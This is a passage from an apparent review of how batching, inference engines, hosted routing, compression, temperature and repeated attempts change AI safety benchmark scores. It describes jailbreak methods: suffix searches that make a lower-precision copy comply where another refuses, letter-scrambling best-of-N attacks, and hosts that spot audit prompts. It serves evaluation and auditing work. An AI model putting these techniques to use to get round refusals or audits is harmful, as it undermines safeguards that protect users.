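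The second study covered 15 models and 127,224 records and did not find the same gap. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across the models. At the highest rate, about six labels would change in a benchmark of 264 requests, which could move the score by up to 2.4 points if they all changed in the same direction. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but 15 models are too few to rule out a connection.

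How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does. Testers can still use it by comparing two sets of texts without a grader, then focusing grading on the models whose text changes most.

The direction of batching's effect on safety differed between studies. In the second study, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. In the third, 28 of 31 flips went towards the unsafe answer. The studies used different models and conditions, so neither result is a reliable guide to how a new model will behave.

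In the third study, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect across 14,250 records on vLLM. However, the smallest effect the study could detect was 4.7 percentage points, nearly 30 times the 0.16% flip rate from the first study, so it could rule out only a large effect. The server's logs also showed that requests had actually shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would have diluted any effect.

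In the fourth study, Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had flipped in the first study. Standard vLLM produced 22 label flips and 25 text changes. With vLLM's batch-invariant kernels on, there were no label flips or text changes. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused these flips, because the model, the prompts and the GPU stayed the same. Because every prompt was chosen for having flipped before, the 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals flip in general. The result covers only one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and the three small models from the first study.

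Nobody has shown that larger models, or models spread over several GPUs, behave the same way. For now, it is sensible to follow Kadadekar's recommendation and test refusals alongside capability questions at the batch setting the service uses.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to divide up the work the same way at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

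Attention is harder because the model has to sum over all the earlier tokens, which would take too long on a single core. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free and two pieces of 500 when only two are. The lab's version always cuts pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. Because the split doesn't depend on how busy the server is, the rounding stays the same.

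Both main open engines now offer this as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the lab's work. A tester can turn the feature on in vLLM with one setting, but vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels it a beta. The documentation lists the models the developers have checked it on and warns of an exception for some unusual model sizes on several GPUs. A tester using a model not on the list should verify the feature by running the same prompts alone and in full batches.

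The new kernels are slower. In the lab's first test, on one GPU and an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. More recent measurements on larger models show larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode, depending on the load, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Some of these figures come from overloaded servers, where growing queues exaggerate the difference.

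The slowdown can also affect users who didn't ask for deterministic answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when only one of 11 requests on a server needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Researchers have found several ways to make batch-invariant inference faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that the variation arises when the engine picks a different kernel for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance. In their own tests, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard engines. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with dummy entries so that the kernels always get inputs of the same shape. Qi and colleagues fix the shape only for requests that need consistent results, and report that their method runs more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant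 mode.

A safety tester can usually use even the slower modes, since a benchmark of a few hundred prompts is a small job. A company serving millions of users may be unwilling to use them. If it tests in deterministic mode but serves in standard mode, it creates the deployment gap that Pape and colleagues warn about.

### Why a repeatable answer may not be representative

Batch-invariant kernels let a server compute the same result for a prompt regardless of which other requests are in the batch. Results can still differ on a different GPU or inference engine, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the kernels don't make the choice between them any more correct.

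In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each produced identical text whether the system processed 64 problems at a time or all of them at once. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63% and Detent scored 94.16%, a difference of seven problems. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but rerunning either system would not reveal this, because each would return its own score every time. The lack of variation between reruns is therefore not evidence that either score is precise.

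The same model can refuse a harmful prompt every time on one GPU and comply every time on another. This can happen when "I" (as in "I can't") and "Sure" are nearly tied as the first token and the server is batch-invariant and runs at temperature zero. Repeating the prompt 1,000 times on the same server then gives no more information than running it once.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that safety checks based on one greedy answer systematically underestimate risk, because they miss harmful answers that are less likely than the refusal. This is true for a prompt that the model would refuse 90% of the time, where greedy decoding shows no risk but sampling would show some. But if the model would comply 60% of the time, the greedy answer is harmful every time and overstates the rate. Whether the overall estimate is too low depends on how many prompts are of each kind, and for a model that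 refuses most harmful requests it probably is.

Deterministic mode is therefore most useful for finding causes. If a model refuses a prompt in only one of two runs in standard mode, but answers consistently in deterministic mode, the tester knows that batching was responsible and can stop looking for a change in the weights. To estimate how often a service gives harmful answers, the tester should use the service's normal kernels, send the prompts under realistic traffic, and repeat the whole set several times.

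## Inference engines, hosted services and compressed models

In tests by Pape and colleagues, changing the inference engine affected scores far more than changing the GPU did. They ran two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, using two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the L40. Each engine's scores changed by less than one percentage point between the GPUs. One model's scores differed between engines by up to 16.6 points on the H100 and 17.2 on the L40.

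### Five engines and one set of weights

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, using five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the engine, they used the same 16-bit weights, applied the prompt template themselves, sent one request at a time and used greedy decoding. The table shows the gap, in points, between the best and worst of the six programs on four benchmarks.

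| Model | GSM8K (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA (facts) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Ollama accounts for most of the two largest gaps. Without it, the DeepSeek model's gap on GSM8K falls to 4.9 points and Llama's to 0.7. The GPQA gaps look large partly because that benchmark has only 198 questions, so a difference of eight questions is a gap of about 4 points.

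Each score is an average over 12 random seeds, but under greedy decoding most engines got exactly the same score with every seed, so the repeats are little help in estimating how precise the scores are.

The safety test used JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine, with an attack success rate of 2.0% on vLLM. The DeepSeek model's rate was 51.8% on vLLM and varied by 8.9 points across the six engines. One plausible reason is that a model that complies about half the time has more prompts on which its response could easily go either way than a model that almost always refuses, so a small disturbance can change more of its responses. If so, the engine should matter most for models with middling scores, though two models are too few to establish this.

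### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

To find out why the engines differed, Pape and colleagues removed suspected causes one at a time and reran GSM8K and GPQA. The table shows how many points each removal raised or lowered the score.

| Cause removed | Engine | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GPQA | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra start token | Ollama | +7.35 | +8.34 | +2.02 | +4.55 |
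| Extra start token | LMDeploy | +4.70 | n/a | 0 | n/a |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | Ollama | +11.67 | +1.67 | +1.52 | +2.02 |
| Prefix caching | Ollama | −0.47 | −1.06 | +3.54 | +1.01 |
| CUDA graphs | vLLM | +0.15 | +0.15 | −1.52 | −0.51 |
| Arbitrary tie-breaking | LMDeploy | +0.06 | −0.45 | −3.54 | 0 |

The first two causes are defaults that a tester can correct. The extra start-of-text token changes the prompt. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text. A value of 1.0 turns it off, but Ollama's default was 1.1. Working through a mathematics problem requires repeating numbers and words, which probably explains why the penalty hurt the reasoning model so much. The first default did not affect Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token, and the penalty happened to make no net difference to its scores.

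Added together, the two corrections would raise the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score on Ollama by 19 points, but the gap to the reference was only 16.6 points. Their effects must overlap, so there is no clean way to divide the gap between them.

The other causes are numerical. Prefix caching and CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time, can both change how the engine rounds. When two tokens have exactly the same logit, the reference software picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search returns. The largest of these effects changed the GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, raising it in one case and lowering it in another. Pape and colleagues looked for a single layer responsible and found none. Small differences built up from layer to layer until a different token ranked highest.

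They did not repeat this exercise on JailbreakBench, so some or all of the 8.9-point swing in attack success may come from a start token or a penalty that a tester could have switched off, and any remainder from drift. A tester who sees such a swing should compare the exact tokens that reach each model, set every sampling parameter explicitly, and then measure again. Any remaining difference is what users of different engines would experience with matched settings.

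Developers can also make a model look safer through their choice of engine. Four of the six programs had the best average rank for at least one model, so no engine is the safe or neutral choice. A developer who tried all six and published the lowest attack success rate would understate the risk, even if they reported which engine they used. Pape and colleagues recommend committing to an engine before testing, though they found no evidence that anyone had picked one to improve a result.

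Readers often can't tell which inference engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues used a language model, with manual spot checks, to go through more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that ran open models. Of these, 2,257 linked to no code, and 1,437 of those (16% of the 9,018) didn't name the engine either. Of the 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, 460 had no source code left in them and another 1,778 didn't list the software versions needed to run the code.

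### What an outside tester cannot see

Testers who run the model on their own machine can find a hidden start token, but those who use a hosted service usually can't, because the host controls everything between the request and the answer. The most important unknowns are which machine runs the model, at what precision, and whether the host has changed anything since the last test.

Routing services pass each request to one of many hosts that offer the same open model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured the effect on a simple labelling task. They used a popular router, OpenRouter, to ask eight models for the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, only 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times, whereas every label repeated on the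 researchers' own hardware. The routed labels were therefore less reproducible than social scientists are often told to expect from an open model at temperature zero.

Agreement on all 100 attempts is a strict standard. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of departing from the usual label, only about 37% of sentences would meet it, so the low figures don't mean that most individual labels are unreliable. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within hosts, so testing on a single host would remove less than half of it. The task was political labelling, so the figures don't show how often a model would switch between refusing and answering, but using a language model to grade answers as safe or unsafe is a similar task.

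A tester who must use a router can at least change its defaults. According to its documentation, OpenRouter by default sends a request to a backup host when the first choice is unavailable, and it may choose a host that doesn't support every setting in the request. One option turns off the backups, and another restricts the choice to hosts that support all the requested settings.

The same model can also perform differently on average depending on the host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts. The company found surprising differences, the largest on a mathematics competition. It averaged 32 runs per host, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the differences.

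Changes over time are harder to notice because the model's name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts, after bad updates or unauthorised changes by employees. The chatbot could behave differently without any change to its weights. A safety score from the week before such a change was measured on a different version of the service.

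### Faults that the operator's own tests missed

The company running a service can overlook these problems too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults in its serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers for parts of August and September that year.

- From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how it spread traffic.
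- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations.

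An older workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. In a safety test, if the most likely first token begins a refusal and the server drops it, greedy decoding picks the next most likely token, which may begin a harmful answer.

Anthropic began investigating because users complained. Its evaluations hadn't caught the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests. A fault is also hard to detect when it affects few requests. If a tester had sent the MLCommons benchmark's 264 requests while the first fault affected 0.8% of traffic, about two would have reached a wrongly configured server. Even if both answers had changed from refusals to harmful ones, the attack success rate would have risen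 by only 0.8 percentage points.

That calculation assumes the service routes each request independently. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got many bad answers while most got none, and an average over all users would have hidden this. A tester can guard against sticky routing by spreading a run over several accounts, sessions and days.

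Anthropic's account covers answer quality but gives no refusal rates, so the effect of these faults on safety is unknown. The second and third faults didn't affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms, so a safety score measured on one platform would have been a poor guide to another during those weeks. Anthropic responded by building evaluations that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

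### Testing which model a host is serving

Outsiders can't inspect a host's servers, but they can compare its answers with answers from the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal test, on which later work has built. The auditor runs the weights to collect one set of answers, then sends the same prompts to the host, with the same settings, to collect another. Let the similarity of two answers to the same prompt be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test calculates

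distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host),

where each S is the average similarity between pairs of answers drawn from the sets named. If the host runs the same model in the same way, answers from different sets should match as often as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose that reference answers match one another at 12 positions on average, the host's answers match one another at 14, and answers from different sets match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6.

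The auditor can use a two-sample test to judge whether chance could produce a distance of 6. The auditor pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows what distances appear when the two sets have no real difference. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the host's answers come from a different distribution.

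With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical known change in about three out of four trials. The changes included 8-bit and 4-bit compression and a hidden watermark. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular host) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit behaviour as faithful and still flagged 11 endpoints. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

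Together AI, a company that Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and say they shared nothing with any host before publication. Their list shows that unannounced differences were common, but two years later it is no guide to which hosts are faithful.

A flagged host isn't necessarily more dangerous. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. A host that passes might still refuse harmful requests differently, because the main test asked models to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. A safety tester can use harmful requests as the prompts instead, and compare refusal labels rather than tokens. The test then responds only to a change in how often the model refuses, but it needs more answers to detect one.

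*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the method to three "shadow APIs", vendors that resell access to well-known models. An API is the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. The researchers compared these vendors with the official services on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and on mathematics and science questions. The answers from one vendor's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from the official models' answers on both the mathematics and the science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a vendor as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

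A dishonest host could also recognise audit requests and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that uses natural-looking questions and asks each only once, so that the audit resembles ordinary traffic. The same precaution makes sense for safety benchmarks, whose prompts are public and easy to spot.

### Sensitive alarms and tolerant ones

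Gao's test takes hundreds of answers, so repeating it every day for many services is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a method about 1,000 times cheaper. It requests a single token of output and tracks the average log probability that the service reports for each candidate token. It could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. But many services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied and measures how often each one appears. A tiny change in the model can alter that balance sharply. The researchers tried this method on 131 endpoints from 34 hosts, at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

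These methods are too sensitive to be good safety metrics. A near-tie that reveals one step of training could also respond to a new kernel or a different GPU, so an alarm can't show that risk has changed. It is useful instead for deciding when to rerun the safety benchmark. The check costs so little that a tester can run it daily and run the benchmark only when it detects a change.

Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, which change a model's answers and make it harder to tell whether a host has substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes honest changes from substitution by how probable the answers are under the claimed model. An honest change of settings shifts the probabilities of all the answers, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stay improbable at any temperature. The method counts those answers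 and compares the count with a threshold set on the genuine model under a range of honest settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a host diverted 10% of requests to another model, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases.

Partial substitution is hard to detect because most answers are genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of requests that an audit needs as

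requests = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q),

where ε is the share of requests that the host diverts, q is the chance that the auditor can recognise a diverted answer, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. If a host diverts 10% of requests, the auditor can recognise one diverted answer in five, and a 5% chance of missing it is acceptable, the audit needs about 150 requests. If the auditor can recognise only one in fifty, it needs about 1,500.

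### Compressed copies as different models

Compression is a common reason for a host's answers to differ, and it changes the model's weights as well as how the model is served. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits allow 16 values, which are 0.1 apart if evenly spaced, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Eight bits allow 256 values, and the same weight becomes about 0.135. The compressed model uses the altered weight for every request, so repeating a test won't average out the error, though it can average out rounding errors that vary with the batch. Batch-invariant kernels won't remove the error either.

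Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can detect a compressed copy of a model. Gao's test detected 8-bit and 4-bit copies well. The paper on rank-based tests cites evidence that fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic answers, fails to detect them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* substituted a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model for the 16-bit original and found that detection depended on the model and the prompts. These results are compatible if fingerprints capture the traits that distinguish one model from another, since a compressed copy keeps most of those traits. An auditor who wants to rule out compression needs a test that has been shown to detect it.

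Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, looked for harmful requests that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. They took 50 requests from AdvBench and searched for text to add to each, using two copies of the model at different precisions. At every step, the search favoured text that made one copy more likely to begin a harmful answer and the other more likely to refuse. Both copies used greedy decoding, and only their precision differed. As a control, they loaded two copies at the same precision, and the outputs were identical.

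The table shows the share of requests for which the search succeeded within 500 steps. In each column, the model refused in the first format and complied in the second. FP16, like BF16, is a 16-bit floating-point format, while INT16 and INT8 store numbers as 16-bit and 8-bit integers.

| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
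| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit integers made such prompts easier to find. Successful searches took 21 steps on average, compared with 63 for the two floating-point formats. But searches still found disagreements between the floating-point formats on most requests, even though both use the same number of bits.

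These rates measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, not how often ordinary prompts would give different results. When Wang and colleagues used undirected methods such as random search for up to 200 steps, they found disagreements between BF16 and FP16 for only 2% to 8% of requests on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. A standard jailbreak attack, which tries only to make the FP16 copy comply, found disagreements for 50% of requests on Vicuna and 8% on Llama-2. Their statement that more than two-thirds of harmful requests can get past a model's safeguards "solely by changing inference precision" is misleading, because the attacker also needs the specially constructed text. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the grader judged only the wording of each answer's first sentence, so an answer that opened with "Sure" and then said nothing useful would have counted as a jailbreak.

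With a limit of 200 steps, the search found prompts that BF16 refused and FP16 answered for 73.5% of requests on average, and prompts that FP16 refused and BF16 answered for 64.5%. On Llama-2, the second kind was slightly more common. If changing the format creates failures in both directions, a model's average attack success rate may barely change even though different prompts succeed. Only a paired test would show that difference.

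The high rates are relevant to claims about a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can choose the format and run the search. A host that moves its service from 16 to 8 bits mainly needs to know whether ordinary harmful requests and known jailbreaks now succeed more often. The study doesn't measure that, has no results for 4-bit copies, and uses models that are several years old. The host therefore has to run its own benchmark on both copies and compare the labels. Showing that the compressed copy has kept its mathematical or coding ability isn't enough, because refusals may change even when capability doesn't.

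The host should also repeat the search for jailbreaks on the compressed copy. If a tester only replays attacks developed on another copy, some will fail because they were fitted to that copy's rounding, and the compressed copy will look safer than it is. For half of the requests, the standard attack on Vicuna produced a prompt that worked in FP16 but failed in BF16.

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to make models more consistent across formats. The first is to do safety training at low precision, because Guanaco, a model trained in 4-bit form, was less affected than Mistral. Their results give this little support, since Llama-2 was less affected than Guanaco in every column. The second is to compress only part of the model. A host could keep the first layer, the early attention layers and the final stages that produce the logits at higher precision, because the differences between formats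 grew most sharply there. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether this would preserve refusals.

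## Temperature, random seeds and the number of attempts

Running a model on a new engine or compressing it changes its logits. Temperature changes only how the engine picks a token from the logits, so a tester can work out part of its effect in advance.

When only "I" (a refusal) and "Sure" (compliance) are in contention for the first token, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, called the softmax, reduces to

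P("Sure") = 1 / (1 + exp(d/T)),

where d is the number of logits by which "I" leads and T is the temperature. The table shows the chance that the answer opens with "Sure".

| Lead of "I" over "Sure" | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 logits | 0% | under 0.001% | 0.09% | 2.9% |
| 4 logits | 0% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 1 logit | 0% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |
| −1 logit ("Sure" leads) | 100% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

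At any temperature above zero, each of these prompts has a probability of making the model start a harmful answer, rather than being simply safe or unsafe. A single test result is one random draw, and the closer the probability is to 50%, the less reliably one result predicts the next.

Raising the temperature moves every probability in the table towards 50%, so prompts that the model usually refuses become riskier and prompts that it usually answers become safer. A benchmark's average can therefore rise or fall, although it should normally rise for a model that refuses most harmful requests.

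Real answers are longer than two tokens, but the first few tokens strongly influence whether the model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal wording, and the rest refused in other words.

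At temperature 2, seven models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. These figures overstate the danger, because a non-refusal may only deflect the request, and about half of the test prompts were harmless, so the models should have answered them.

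The engine samples tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. Fixing the seed makes a run at temperature 1 repeatable if the logits are also identical, but the run still samples only one response per prompt. Running several seeds shows how much the score varies by chance.

### How often the label changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a safety label changes with the temperature and random seed. The study sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 70,080 answers. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For each model, a prompt's stability index is the share of its 20 answers with the most common label. If a model refuses 17 times and complies three times, the index is 0.85.

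Averaged over the four models, the index for answers at a single temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, which means the share of answers that differed from their prompt's usual label rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label flipped at least once across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
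|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so sampling can't cause the flips at temperature 0. Rounding is the likely cause, because Larsen used vLLM with its default kernels and batches of 32, and Qwen2.5 7B gave identical text across seeds only 17.6% of the time. Some of the changed labels are probably grading errors. Larsen disagrees because identical texts almost always got identical labels, but a grader can label identical texts consistently and still mislabel a reworded refusal, as Kadadekar's manual review of batching flips showed. When Larsen recalculated the flips for two of the models using only answers on which two graders agreed, the share of prompts with at least one flip in their 20 answers fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

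Many of the flips involved requests whose harm is debatable. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% had an index below 0.8, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Lower stability did not mean more harm either. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests this may be because its answers became less coherent. The index measures how far to trust a single answer, so a model that complied with every request would have a perfect index of 1.

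To find out how many answers a tester needs, Larsen compared the labels of single answers with the most common label among the five seeds at the same temperature. They matched on 97.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1. Both percentages slightly overstate how reliable single answers are, because each single answer is also one of the five that determine the most common label.

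Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for a deployment decision. This advice is meant for finding a prompt's usual label, so it doesn't suit tests for rare harm. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 1% of the time, three answers have a 3% chance of including a harmful one. A tester would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Why the number of attempts belongs in the metric

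Suppose that each attempt at a prompt has probability p of drawing a harmful answer, and that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success against a model, 100 independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. Against a model where one attempt has a 0.2% chance, 100 attempts have an 18.1% chance. A test with one attempt per prompt would need about 23,500 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.1 percentage points. For an attacker whose script retries 100 times, the difference is nearly nine points. An attack success rate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, since the same model can score 0.1% with one attempt and 9.5% with 100.

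Independence means that the result of one attempt does not affect the next and that p stays the same. A deterministic server under greedy decoding completely breaks this assumption, because 100 attempts produce the same answer. Sticky routing partly breaks it, because a user's attempts all reach the same server and tend to succeed or fail together. In both cases the formula overstates how much retrying helps. It may understate the risk from an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

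The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. Two benchmarks of 1,000 prompts can have the same average p of 0.1% but give different results. If every prompt has a p of 0.1%, 100 attempts succeed on about 9.5% of prompts. If ten prompts have a p of 10% and the rest have zero, 100 attempts succeed on almost all of the ten and no others, or about 1% of prompts. Putting the average p into the formula always gives a figure at least as high as the true one, so a tester needs to estimate p for each prompt or how p varies among prompts.

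### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers stress components to make faults appear sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends each prompt many times at several temperatures, treats every answer as an independent trial and reports the share that fail. Multiplying this share by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. Broadwater acknowledges that answers from a real service may be correlated, in which case the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

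Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by risk categories, and collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports about 225 prompts.

In Broadwater's main result, two models had similar safety scores when tested with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, out of a possible 1. With 100 answers per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing had hidden the difference.

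The paper's own figures don't support this explanation. Taking 100 answers per prompt instead of three makes the average score more precise and shows which prompts fail occasionally, but it doesn't change the expected score. The paper's scoring rule gives half a mark to an answer that neither refuses clearly nor gives direct help. Under that rule, the labels from the longer run imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma. If that is the expected score, 270 answers are very unlikely to average 0.978 by chance, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

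The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. APST counts every answer that is not both safe and coherent, and most of GPT-OSS's failures under this definition were gibberish. If only harmful answers count, the failure rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

Temperature had no consistent effect. In a preliminary run, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, the failure rates of three models barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%.

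### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 1,000 attempts on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so testers want to predict the result from fewer. Putting each prompt's measured success rate into the formula gives poor predictions when successes are rare. If p is 0.5%, 100 attempts will produce no success about 61% of the time. The tester will then estimate p as zero and predict that no number of attempts will work, even though 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

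Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid the problem by estimating how p varies across prompts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and finds the curve that best fits the number of successes on each prompt. One of the curve's two parameters, α, describes how thickly the prompts cluster near zero. It determines how quickly the remaining prompts give way as attempts increase:

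ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where ASR(n) is the share of prompts on which at least one of the n attempts made so far succeeded, and N is the larger number of attempts to predict. Suppose that 60% of prompts have succeeded within 100 attempts. The predicted share at 1,000 attempts is 84% if α is 0.4 and 75% if α is 0.2.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. One attack, which randomly alters the letters in a prompt, succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%. The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. On a single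 attempt, this attack was less successful than one that adds a specially generated ending to the prompt, but by 15 attempts it was more successful.
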